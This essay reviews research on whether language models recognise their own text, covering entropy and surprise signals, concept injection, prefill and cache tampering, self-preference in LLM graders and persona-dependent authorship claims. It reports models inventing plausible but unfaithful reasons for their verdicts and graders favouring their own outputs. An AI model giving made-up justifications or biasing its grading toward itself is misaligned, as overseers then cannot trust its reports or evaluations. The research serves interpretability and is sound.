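Besides surprise and entropy, a stored intention could also be evidence. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment in which Claude had to continue the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyme, and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Attention then carried the plan forward, along with much other information. By their count, when Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 connections to earlier positions (8 heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions), each with a signal of 128 numbers. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would have to build its own plan from the words alone and might end the line with "a lifelong habit".

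Suppose someone inserts that ending into Claude's reply. The stored "rabbit" then conflicts with the text, which is evidence that the present run didn't choose the words. It is not conclusive, because random sampling can also lead a network away from its plan. The strength of the evidence again depends on the ratio of how often such conflicts occur after an insertion to how often they occur without one. To detect a conflict, the network has to keep its plan available and compare it with what followed.

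States that track whether the network knows something are evidence about the network's knowledge, but they have little to do with who wrote the text. In the example of Alice and Bob, an internal signal that the 2024 Olympics are familiar would show that the network's knowledge extends past 2020, even while Bob truthfully says that his doesn't.

A disturbance is different because it doesn't come from the text. When researchers inject a vector v, the activations at that layer become

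f(text, weights) + v

and a copy that receives only the transcript recomputes them without v. A disturbance can therefore distinguish the present run from an undisturbed copy, which surprise and stored intentions cannot do if the copy has the same text. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues suggests why detection is possible in principle. Only finitely many texts fit into a context window, so the activations that texts can produce are isolated points, and an arbitrary added vector almost certainly leads to a point that no text produces. But the network has no list of these points. A vector for "bread" may also resemble the effect of reading about bread so closely that the network treats the two alike. And if it does notice something, it has learned that its processing was unusual, which is a long way from knowing which character is speaking.

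### Behaving as if one compared hypotheses

Networks may already perform something like the calculation with q and r whenever they read. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, wanted to explain why a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 considers "Polish" most likely, although nobody trained it to learn from examples. Xie and colleagues assume that a hidden concept θ governs each training document, for instance the usual structure of a short biography. A network that predicts such documents perfectly must average over the concepts:

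P(next | text) = Σ P(next | θ, text) × P(θ | text), with the sum running over all concepts θ

After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one θ* is proportional to

exp(n × r_n(θ)), where r_n(θ) = (1/n) ln [P(text | θ) / P(text | θ*)]

The same likelihood ratio applies here, with concepts in place of authors. A prompt made of unrelated examples is unusual compared with the training documents, which introduces an error. If the divergence between the concepts is larger than this error, r_n settles at a negative value, the weight of the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially, and the prediction becomes optimal. In experiments with small networks and artificial documents, the ability depended on whether the training data contained such concepts.

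If θ is the author of a document, the theory describes a network that infers who is writing as it reads. Asvin G. and Lindsey's model should then show this inference on text in a character's voice, and G. reports a consistent result. He had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answer a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. He then ran each answer through the same network under a prompt for a generic helpful assistant and recorded the surprise. At first it was two to three times as high as under the original role prompt. The gap narrowed over several dozen tokens, as expected if the network gradually shifted its weight from the Assistant to the character.

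But the theory covers only the network's predictions and leaves open how the network arrives at them. Xie and colleagues assume that the network reproduces the distribution of its training documents exactly. In the three-token example, a reader who starts from even odds gives the first token a probability of 0.70, which rises to 0.89 once the odds reach 40 to 1 for q. A table that listed the right probability for every possible text would make the same predictions, and no entry in it would represent the odds or either author. A network could also learn to predict the next token directly from the frequency of a few telltale words. A similar shortcut could explain the narrowing gap in G.'s experiment, since a network that tends to repeat the vocabulary and rhythm of the preceding text would adapt to a pirate without representing who is speaking.

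The predictions may not be Bayesian. A Bayesian reader's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it could hold after the next observation, weighted by how likely it thinks each observation is. In the example, 0.70 can rise to 0.76 or fall to 0.56 or 0.58, depending on the next token, and the weighted average is still 0.70. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to obtain expert judgements for statistics, cites researchers who found that language models violate this condition and concluded that they do not learn from their prompts in a Bayesian way. It also cites others who think this learning is consistent with Bayes' rule.

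A network could infer that a passage comes from a certain novelist without considering "I wrote this" as a possibility, since it wrote none of its pretraining text. G. suggests that post-trained models do consider it. On his account, when someone asks a model in some role whether it wrote a text, "me" would mean that the probability has stayed on that role, and "someone else" that it has moved away. He calls this idea speculative and does not test it directly. Testing it would require finding a quantity in the activations that tracks the odds between the two answers, and then changing it. If that quantity represents the comparison, the change should alter both what the model predicts next and whether it claims the text as its own.

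## Recognising one's own words while writing them

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked inside Llama-3.1-70B for quantities of roughly this kind. They found an internal signal for surprise that changes how sharply the model predicts its next word, and information stored while the model reads a request that changes whether it claims to have written its reply. The two appear to be separate, which complicates G.'s proposal that a single comparison would account for both effects.

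### Lower entropy on the model's own text

The basic measurement needs only a model's output probabilities. Five post-trained models answered the same 20 questions, such as "What causes thunder and lightning?" and "How do I make a good cup of coffee?" Each model then read its own answers and those of the other four, while the researchers recorded the entropy of its next-token predictions. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

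The experiment shows that a model's predictions have lower entropy partway through its own answer than partway through another model's. This doesn't follow from the fact that average surprise equals entropy on a model's own text, since that is true whether the entropy is high or low.

Exchanging the answers matters because some texts are easy for every reader and some models are confident about everything. Suppose these were the only influences, so that the entropy of reader i on a text by author j was

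H(i, j) = a(i) + b(j)

where a(i) depends only on the reader and b(j) only on the text. All five models would then have their lowest entropy on the same author's answers, those with the smallest b. Since each had its lowest entropy on its own, the match between reader and author must also make a difference.

Overall, Asvin G. and Lindsey found that entropy on on-policy text was a third to a quarter of its value on off-policy text. The gap grew with model size, from about zero at 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at 70 billion. These numbers are small because post-trained models usually give one token most of the probability. If only two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.1 nats means that the likelier one has a probability of about 98%, and 0.4 nats means about 86%.

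Researchers have long known that post-training reduces entropy, but Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the reduction occurs mainly in the Assistant's turn and is larger when the model reads its own earlier output there. Comparing a model's chat replies with web pages therefore mixes the effect of the turn with the effect of authorship. The exchange of answers among five models tests authorship more cleanly because all the texts are chat replies.

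### A signal for surprise

Asvin G. and Lindsey attribute part of the gap to how surprising each incoming token is. For a fixed context, they measured the entropy H of the model's prediction, appended a token from a chosen rank of the predicted distribution, and measured the entropy H′ of the next prediction. In one example, "were" was the most likely token, and "lived" and "built" ranked lower. They repeated this for twenty ranks in each context, changing only the last token. They tested the post-trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 20 chat prompts and 50 passages of web text, and its base model on the same web passages.

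The results lay close to a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, which is the token's surprise S minus the model's expected surprise, divided by that expected surprise. With hypothetical values of a = 0.1 for the slope and β = 0, an expected surprise of 0.5 nats and an actual surprise of 2 nats would raise the model's entropy by about 30%.

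The slope was similar in all three settings. The intercept β was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in chat. When a model samples text at temperature 1, excess surprise averages zero, so with an intercept of zero its entropy should stay level, as it does when the base model continues web text. At lower temperatures, unsurprising tokens accumulate and the base model's entropy declines. In chat, entropy falls even after a token that is exactly as surprising as the model expected, while another author's words are usually more surprising than expected and raise it again. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the chat contexts at the start of the reply, so the negative intercept may partly reflect how replies open and may not hold hundreds of tokens later.

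Swapping a token changes more than its surprise, however. A rare word may also introduce a new subject, which could raise entropy even if the network does not track surprise. The researchers therefore sorted recorded activations into bins by the surprise of the incoming token and averaged each bin. Then, without changing the text, they pushed the activations in the lower half of the network (layers 0 to 39) halfway from the overall mean towards one of these averages. Pushes towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and pushes towards low surprise reduced it.

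The decodable representations of entropy, by contrast, had little causal effect. When the researchers pushed activations towards entropy averages that spanned 0.93 nats, the output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. Pushing along the surprise representation over a comparable range moved the output entropy by about as much as the bins differed. The difference is large, though the comparison isn't quite even, since the pushes along the entropy representation were stronger but covered only layers 4 to 20.

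The base model already has a weaker form of the mechanism. Its entropy also rises when text is more surprising than expected, but does not fall when text is only as surprising as expected. Such a mechanism is useful for reading other people's writing, because a passage that has just contained an unlikely word will probably contain more. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper similarly says that tracking how likely the tokens have been helps a model judge how predictable the context is. The core of the mechanism therefore does not require distinguishing the model's own words from anyone else's, and whatever is specific to the Assistant's turn comes from post-training.

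Post-training also affects how the network encodes these quantities. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reads web text, it encodes surprise and most related quantities along broadly the same directions as the base model (cosine similarities between 0.33 and 0.74, where 1 means an identical direction). In its own chat replies, the similarities are slightly negative, although the values mostly keep their arrangement relative to one another. A later layer could in principle use this change of direction to distinguish writing from reading. But the experiment compared the model's own chat replies with other people's web pages, so format, genre and authorship all changed at once.

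### Plans made before the first token

Asvin G. and Lindsey also studied semantic entropy, their term for a model's uncertainty about the topic of a whole reply. They used eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each at temperature 1. For all eight requests, the post-trained model chose its most common topic more often than the base model did and covered fewer topics, so its topic is largely settled before it writes anything.

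A topic can be settled in two ways. The network may already have stored "pizza" in its activations, or it may only be so strongly biased towards pizza that nearly every sample is about it. Counting how often each topic comes up cannot distinguish between the two.

The researchers then made the reply depart from the model's presumed plan. They paired each open request with a specific one of the same length, for example "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They took the opening of the model's reply to the specific request, "Haggis is", and placed it after both requests. These words are on-policy after the specific request, but after the open one they are the model's own phrasing on a topic it would probably not have chosen. From the sixth token to the 300th, the post-trained model had higher entropy after the open request in every domain. The base model showed the opposite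 pattern, presumably because it had no settled topic for the opening to contradict, and the mention of haggis narrowed down what might follow.

A stored plan would explain this result, but so might the surprise signal, since "Haggis" is an unlikely word after an open request.

### Disowning a word

Lindsey's Transformer Circuits Thread paper tests more directly whether a model consults an earlier state. Claude normally disowns the prefilled word "bread" as an accident. Lindsey left the conversation's text unchanged but injected the vector for "bread" into the activations at the tokens of the sentence Claude had been given to read, before the prefilled reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it, though in the "bread" example it went on to find its reason bizarre and back away from it. Lindsey had recorded the vector just before Claude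 answers a request to talk about bread, so it plausibly resembles an intention to say the word.

He repeated this with 50 random sentence-word pairs and had another Claude model judge whether Claude denied meaning to say the word in each answer. He compared injecting the matching vector with injecting nothing and with injecting the vector for an unrelated word. The matching vector reduced denials. The effect occurred within a limited range of layers and was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. When he injected the same vector after the prefill, at the tokens where Claude is asked whether it meant to say the word, he found no similar effect. This last result rules out the simplest bypass, in which a "bread" vector makes Claude speak well of bread whenever the subject comes up.

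If Claude judged whether it had chosen the word only by rereading the conversation, the injection would make no difference. Since the answer changed, it must depend on activations from before the word appeared. Claude is wrong after the injection about who chose "bread", but this is the error one would expect if it checks its reply against an earlier state.

It is less clear that this state is an intention. The vector might instead have changed how the network represented the sentence, so that "bread" later fit as a natural association, or it might have made "bread" less surprising when it appeared. Lindsey suggests that attention heads could perform the check, with a query representing what the Assistant said and a key representing what it was about to say, but he offers this only as a possible mechanism.

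Claude Opus 4.1 and 4 showed the largest reductions in denials, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones. Lindsey took each model's best result over all layers and injection strengths, so these comparisons describe favourable conditions. He calls failures of introspection the norm across his experiments.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models notice an ordinary prefill, without injection. They used harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted an argument for one side into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether the text came from "me" or "not me". When the argument opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected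 the insertion in 9 to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted, and it never said that unaltered text was not its own. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. Four of the eight models tested did better than chance.

### Changing the verdict after the reply

Lindsey injected the vector before "bread" appeared, so it could have worked by making the word less surprising. Asvin G. and Lindsey ruled this out in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by intervening only after the reply. They told the model there was an even chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. It had to answer the user's request, analyse its answer and end with a verdict, "PREFILLED" or "NOT PREFILLED". The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values at the request's tokens with those computed from the paired request.

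In one version of the test, the model freely chooses a food and writes about it. It would normally conclude, correctly, that nobody had prefilled the answer. After the researchers replace the cached open request with the one for haggis, it wrongly answers "PREFILLED". They produced this error in all eight domains, but in only five when they replaced the cache from the first token of the reply onwards.

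The other version makes the model classify prefilled words as its own. The researchers placed an opening on a specific topic after an open request. In the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave "PREFILLED" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the open request in the cache with the matching specific one, the probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. The replacement still worked when it began as late as the words that open the model's analysis. By then the network had already processed the reply, so the intervention could not change how surprising the reply's tokens had been.

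Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the tokens of the request and compares it with the reply when it has to give a verdict. However, these tokens also carry the wording of the request. If the cache holds a request to describe haggis and the reply is about pizza, the mismatch is good reason to suspect tampering, even for an outsider who reads both. Lindsey's injection in Claude avoids this problem because the words of the sentence stay the same, but it doesn't rule out surprise as an explanation. Each experiment addresses the other's weakness, though on a different model, and neither alone shows that a model checks its reply against an intention.

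The researchers also checked whether the verdict in Llama depends on the surprise representation in some other way. They calculated how the replacement changed what attention carried from the request to later positions. When they passed on only the part of that change along their entropy and surprise representations, the verdict stayed as it was without the replacement. When they passed on only the rest, they reproduced the full effect. They conclude that the mechanism a model uses to say "I did not write that" is different from the one that lowers its entropy on its own text. But the test restricts only what the model reads from the request. If the network works out a mismatch later, the result could still appear along the surprise directions.

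Separate mechanisms can still agree most of the time. When G. had the Assistant judge texts by various personas, it claimed to have written a text less often the more surprising the text was to it than to the persona that wrote it (a correlation stronger than −0.8). A pirate's monologue differs from the Assistant's writing in vocabulary, tone and subject, which is enough to affect both how surprising the text is to the Assistant and whether the Assistant claims it.

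The model's explanations for its verdicts deserve less trust than the verdicts. In one transcript, Llama justified the verdict "PREFILLED" by calling its first sentence "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". Its instructions were to look for abrupt changes of style, but the cache experiments suggest that the verdict depends heavily on the topic of the request. The model may therefore be giving a reason that merely sounds appropriate.

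Wang and colleagues found a similar split in behaviour. Besides detection, they measured resistance, meaning that the model returns to its usual preference despite the inserted argument. The correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08 across models and types of insertion. When the insertion came at the start of Claude Opus 4.5's answer, the model flagged the text but went along with it in 28% of cases, and resisted without flagging it in 12%. With insertions in an earlier turn, the figures were 4% and 28%. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models detect it much more often but had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the argument opposed the model's preference. A model can resist without recognising who wrote the text, since one that prefers indie games may simply restate that preference.

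### Confidence on familiar text

The drop in entropy may occur simply because models are confident about predictable text, and their own text is predictable to them. It would then involve no recognition of authorship.

Much of the evidence on entropy fits this reading. The surprise mechanism responds to how well a word matches the model's prediction, whoever wrote it. The formula above implies that entropy would fall further if a human always typed the model's most likely next token than it does when the model samples its own text. The base model is just as sensitive to surprise, although it learned to predict only other people's writing. The negative intercept in chat is an additional effect, but Asvin G. and Lindsey link it to the chat format, and a model might simply be more confident during the Assistant's turn.

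However, familiarity with the words alone cannot explain the entropy gap. The model wrote "Haggis is" in both conditions, and the entropy still depended on the preceding request. It depends on how well the words fit what the model expected at that point. To find out whether authorship adds anything, researchers would have to collect texts the model didn't write that surprise it exactly as much as its own, and see whether the gap remains.

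Activations do contain information about authorship beyond surprise. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences. They then tried to distinguish these summaries from human ones using perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise, and using a linear classifier trained on the models' activations. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random pair of summaries correctly, with 50% as chance. When the models processed each summary together with the prompt that contained the article, perplexity scored between 97% and almost 100%. Without the prompt, it was close to chance for the three Llama models and fell to 32% for Ministral-3-8B, so the human summaries usually surprised that model less than its own did. The classifier still scored about 99% or more without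 the prompt.

So a classifier can recognise a model's own text from the model's activations even when the text's average surprise doesn't distinguish it. But nobody asked the models themselves whether they recognised it. All of the other texts were written by humans, so the classifier may have learned to detect machine-written prose in general. And a model that is writing always has its prompt, and when the prompt was available, surprise was nearly enough to identify the text.

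The cache experiments make it harder to explain explicit verdicts by surprise. These verdicts may depend instead on cues that any reader could use. In longer transcripts of software tasks, Wang and colleagues found that one of their tools had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and removing them substantially changed how often it disowned the text. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the task in it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even to most of its own successful work. Explicit detection fell when Wang and colleagues used examples of a model's real answers to make the inserted text imitate its style.

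A high detection rate can therefore mean little without a control. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of transcripts that falsely showed it starting to do something seriously harmful, but the researchers had no such transcripts that the model had actually written for comparison. The model could have rejected them by reasoning that it would never behave like that.

Wang and colleagues found better evidence by replacing single assistant turns in fixed conversations with text from another source. When asked, several of the 14 models distinguished original turns from replacements well above chance, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. When the models were only asked to continue the conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were the only ones to object to a replaced turn, and they rarely did. In one conversation, the inserted text had the assistant boast of committing fraud. Opus 4.5 refused to go on and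 wrote that the earlier replies "are not things I would actually say". That objection appeals to the Assistant's character, and the model could have made it without any trace of what it had been about to write.

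## Recognising one's own earlier text, and the place of the Assistant

A model that objects to words in its own turn may be comparing them with internal traces of what it was about to say. Those traces are lost when the conversation ends. If a user pastes yesterday's reply into a new conversation, the network recomputes its activations from the words alone, without the plan that produced them. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cognitive tests for language models, describes self-recognition as identifying one's own traces without contextual memory. To do this, a model has to know how it tends to write, much as someone might recognise an old unsigned essay as their own by its style.

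### Recognition and preference

Research on this ability began because developers often use language models to grade model output, and the graders seemed to favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether graders do this because they recognise the writing as their own. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. They then showed each model two summaries of the same article, its own and one by a human or another model, and prompted it to pick its own.

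GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could distinguish its own summaries only from human ones, and when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, its answers conflicted in 89% of cases, averaged over questions about authorship and quality. When the models saw a single summary, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it very rarely identified any text as its own, even when it was.

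After finetuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The better a model was at recognising them, the more strongly it preferred them. Panickssery et al. hypothesise that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it. In one of their two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled "yours", even when the label was wrong. A belief about authorship can therefore change a rating, but this result doesn't show whether the models form such a belief when there is no label.

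Self-preference is weak evidence of self-recognition, because a model may prefer its own text for simpler reasons. The text may be better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always beats a much weaker rival is right to choose itself every time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) adds that earlier studies often drew judges and candidates from the same pool, so each judge faced a different set of rivals. Wataoka and colleagues, whom Asvin G. and Lindsey cite, found that judges favour predictable text whoever wrote it.

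### A direction for "I wrote this"

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, studied self-recognition in the chat and base versions of one small model. At first the chat version could distinguish its texts from those of humans and other models, but it was using length, since its texts were often longer. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, it could still distinguish its writing from a human's, but barely from another chat model's. It may therefore recognise assistant prose in general. Ackerman and Panickssery expected something like this because chat models go through similar post-training.

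In a harder test, the model saw one text at a time and had to say whether it had written it. The researchers counted how often "Yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after a human's, so guessing gives 50%. The chat model scored between 57% and 66% in three datasets and no better than chance in a fourth. The base model was at chance in all four. The model's own texts were more predictable to it than human ones, but it did not seem to judge by this. Its answers hardly depended on predictability, and it would have scored higher in most comparisons if they had.

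The researchers then looked for the judgement inside the chat model. They took 290 pairs of texts that it had classified correctly, subtracted its activations on the human texts from those on its own, and removed directions that merely favour words like "Yes" or "I". Adding the resulting vector around layer 16 made the model claim every text as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny every text. Removing that direction altogether reduced the share of texts it claimed from about half to under 30%. The vector does more than push the model towards saying yes, since it had little effect on unrelated yes-or-no questions. It also worked when the researchers added it only to the tokens of the text being judged and not to the answer, and when they showed the model two texts, they could use it to switch which one the model picked.

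It is less clear what the vector represents. The texts that activated it most were cheery and conversational, and those at the opposite extreme were unpleasant or highly technical. These look like the kinds of writing that post-training encourages and discourages. The base model's activations also lie further along the vector on self-written text, but their position along it is unrelated to the model's answers. In the chat model, the two are weakly correlated (0.11 to 0.15). Base models are generally bad at answering questions, so the base model's failure alone would mean little. Combined with these activation results, it suggests that post-training linked an existing sensitivity to style with the word "I".

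### Models that fail to recognise themselves

Larger models don't always do better. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) collected 100 texts from each of ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked every model whether it had written each of the 1,000 texts. A model that always denied authorship would be right 90% of the time. Most did worse, with an average of 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500 words.

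This doesn't rule out some recognition. Suppose a model labels as its own 30 of the 100 texts it wrote and 70 of the 900 it didn't. It is right only 86% of the time, but it applies the label almost four times as often to its own texts as to others. Ackerman and Panickssery's comparison of probabilities would detect such a difference even in a model that always answers "no". But Bai and colleagues also asked the models to pick the author from a list of all ten, and accuracy was between 10% and 11%, about what guessing gives. The models tended to associate good writing with famous names, and on the longer texts 98% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts.

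The models' reasoning shows other obstacles. In one case, GPT-5 leaned towards denying authorship because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". In another, it ruled itself out because it believed GPT-5 had not been released yet. A model can't choose its own name if it believes that no such model exists, even if it can recognise its own style. Davidson and colleagues had also found no consistent self-recognition in 2024. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper summarises their test, in which the models simply chose the answer they thought best.

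### One network in twenty-three roles

Asvin G. instead asked which texts one network would claim as its own if it spoke as someone else. In the ordinary version of the task, where it speaks as the Assistant, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave the answer "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own one-sentence summaries and close to zero for human ones. It gave "Me" about as high a probability for summaries by its base model, so "Me" seems to mean "something I could have written".

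For the main experiment, G. chose 22 characters, including a librarian, a professor, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. The network played each of them, following the instruction "You are" and the character's name, and wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles. It then judged all the summaries in each of these 22 roles and as the plain Assistant. This gives a matrix with 23 evaluators and 22 writers, in which

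Ev(g; e) = average probability of "Me" when evaluator e reads summaries by writer g

The answers depended on the roles, even though the same network produced every summary and "Me" would always have been correct if it referred to the network. Characters claimed their own summaries with an average probability of 0.78, and no evaluator claimed a character's summaries more readily than that character did. Most characters fell into two groups: those who resemble the Assistant, such as the librarian and the professor, and distinctive ones, such as the pirate and the samurai. Characters tended to claim texts from within their own group and rarely claimed texts from the other.

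Similarity of style could explain the groups but not some of the results within them, because any simple measure of how alike two characters are would be the same in both directions. The pirate claims the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claims the pirate's with a probability of 0.30. The dragon claims the poet's summaries with a probability of 0.96, while the poet claims the dragon's with a probability of 0.18.

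### What the Assistant claims

The Assistant's own row is more orderly. Its claims range from 0.89 for the librarian to 0.05 for the pirate, and G. compared them with two other quantities. One is the distance between a character p and the Assistant inside the network,

d(p) = ‖h(p) − h(Assistant)‖

where h(p) is the average activation in layer 5 (of 80) when the prompt assigns the role p. The other is an entropy gap,

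ΔH(p) = H_Assistant(text by p) − H_p(text by p)

which shows how much less certain the network is about the next word when it reads p's text as the Assistant than when it reads it as p.

Across the 22 characters, claims fell with distance (a correlation of −0.88) and with the entropy gap (−0.81), and the gap grew with distance (+0.66). G. concludes that all three reflect one signal of how distinctive a character is. But they do not overlap completely, because a larger entropy gap still goes with fewer claims when distance is held constant (a partial correlation of about −0.64, calculated from the three correlations above). The correlations also cannot show which features of a character's writing the network uses.

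One might expect other evaluators to follow the same rule, with the evaluator e in place of the Assistant:

H_e(text by g) − H_g(text by g)

This predicts claims well for the professor, the academic and the librarian, with correlations between −0.76 and −0.81, but fails for distinctive characters. For those a different comparison works best:

H_Assistant(text by g) − H_e(text by g)

The rule now depends on the actual writer only through the text. The pirate claims a text when the network is more certain of the next word as a pirate than it would be as the Assistant. Claims can be lopsided, because the pirate can have a large advantage over the Assistant on the dragon's text while the dragon has only a small one on the pirate's.

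G. checked whether any other character would serve equally well as the reference. For seven of the eight most distinctive evaluators, the Assistant was among the best three of 23 candidates. For evaluators that resemble the Assistant, it ranked 15th or lower, and the base model was not a good reference either. When G. predicted the claims of an evaluator he had left out of the analysis, the predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual claims, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

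### Does the model run a likelihood-ratio test?

G. speculates that a model answers "Me" when the probability has stayed on its current role. To explain the matrix, he adds that a model playing another character compares that character with the Assistant. Two results support this idea. The distance between a character and the Assistant correlates with the actual log-likelihood ratio on that character's texts (+0.73), and the Assistant is the best reference for exactly the characters whose voices differ most from its own.

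However, the match with the theory is loose because a likelihood ratio depends on surprise, but G.'s successful predictor uses entropy. The two can differ when the Assistant reads text written in a pirate's voice.

It is also unclear why the Assistant should be the alternative. If the dragon wrote the text, an ideal reasoner would consider the dragon. G. answers that the network has access only to the role in its prompt and to the Assistant, because every character's vector is a departure from the Assistant that the network could undo. But researchers construct these vectors by subtracting the Assistant's activations, and their ability to do this doesn't mean the network performs the same subtraction when asked about authorship.

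For the Assistant's row, G. uses a different ratio, comparing the Assistant with the character who wrote the text. But the Assistant's prompt doesn't name that character either, so by his own argument the network should have no access to it.

Llama's entropy is very low on the Declaration of Independence, which it has memorised, yet it classifies the text as not its own with near certainty. G. regards this as strong evidence against entropy or surprise as the only factor. A likelihood-ratio test could still classify the text correctly if its alternatives included quotation, but G. considers only personas. A more ordinary explanation is that the network has learned who wrote the Declaration. G. also found that Llama identifies famous authors from short passages and that the mechanism shares features with self-recognition. "Me" may therefore be one of many authors the network has learned to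 identify.

G.'s interventions on the network don't test the likelihood-ratio account. He pushed activations in layers 0 to 28 along a direction that represents entropy while the Assistant judged 20 of its own summaries and 20 human ones. For both kinds of summary, a strong push towards low entropy raised the probability of "Me" to about 0.99, and a strong push the other way lowered it to about 0.05. These pushes change how likely the model is to claim any text, and it no longer distinguishes its own from other people's. Ackerman and Panickssery's vector has the same effect at full strength. To support the account, an intervention would have to change the pirate's claims by altering only how well the Assistant predicts the text.

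The effect also depended, oddly, on which tokens were changed. When G. changed only the tokens before the summary, the rate at which the model claimed human texts as its own rose from 0.16 to 0.71. When he changed only the summary's own tokens, in either direction, the model stopped claiming its own texts and never began to claim human ones. About 90% of the effect came from a component that tracks average entropy over the preceding context. A model may therefore judge a text partly by how predictable the preceding context was overall. In the prefill experiments on the same model, entropy and surprise directions had no effect on the verdict. The model could compare its reply with a request it had just read in those experiments, so the two tasks may use different mechanisms.

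### Whose text counts as its own

The matrix shows that explicit claims of authorship follow the character. It can't show whether the network also distinguishes itself from other networks, because only Llama wrote the summaries. For example, we don't know whether Llama, playing a pirate, would claim a text that another model wrote as a pirate.

The drop in entropy on a model's own text depends on the network. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models play a pirate and read all five pirates' answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, and the same happened when all five played a scientist. The drop also depends on the character. When Llama read its own text, entropy was lower if the writing and reading roles matched, and lowest if both were the Assistant. The researchers also replaced Llama's replies in a conversation with those of a much smaller Qwen model, leaving the chat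 format unchanged. The network then represented entropy and surprise along almost entirely different directions. So something in the network distinguishes its own replies from replaced ones, whether or not the Assistant would report the difference.

A text can even carry traces of what happened inside the model during a single run. Ardoin and colleagues added one of two random vectors to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it wrote. When they fed the finished texts back into the model, a classifier that read the activations identified which vector had been added, with an F1 score of about 99% (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms). The activations contained this evidence, but the researchers did not ask the model to report it.

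### When someone else gives the report

If reports depend on the character, changing the speaker should change them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with concept injection in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. In the normal chat format, the model sometimes detected an injection and never reported one that hadn't happened.

The researchers then varied the format by dropping the chat markup, removing the roles, or having the user's side of the conversation report injections instead of the assistant's. The model detected injections less often, but still made no false reports. In two other formats, it did report injections that had not taken place. In one, a researcher named Alice questioned an AI named Bob. In the other, the model had to write a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state.

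A writer who needs a scene about an AI with a planted thought will probably have the AI notice it, because the scene would be dull otherwise. That would explain the false reports, which show what self-report looks like when a character says what the story requires. The formats without roles suggest that detection doesn't require the Assistant's label, but it may still require the Assistant's character, which a post-trained network may keep when nobody assigns it another.

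### How questions about the self move the speaker

The label in the prompt is also an unreliable guide to which character is speaking. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used the activations of three open models to measure this character. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, averaged its activations for each role, and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures to consultants and reviewers. The default Assistant lay almost at the consultant end, although they had not used it to find the direction. They then defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average of the roles, and this axis pointed in much the same direction as the first.

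Moving a model's activations along the axis changes what it says about itself. When Qwen 3 32B was told that it was a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. In base models, a push towards the Assistant's end produced helpful human speakers, such as therapists and consultants, more often, and religious speakers less often. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant from an existing human type and added the idea of being an AI.

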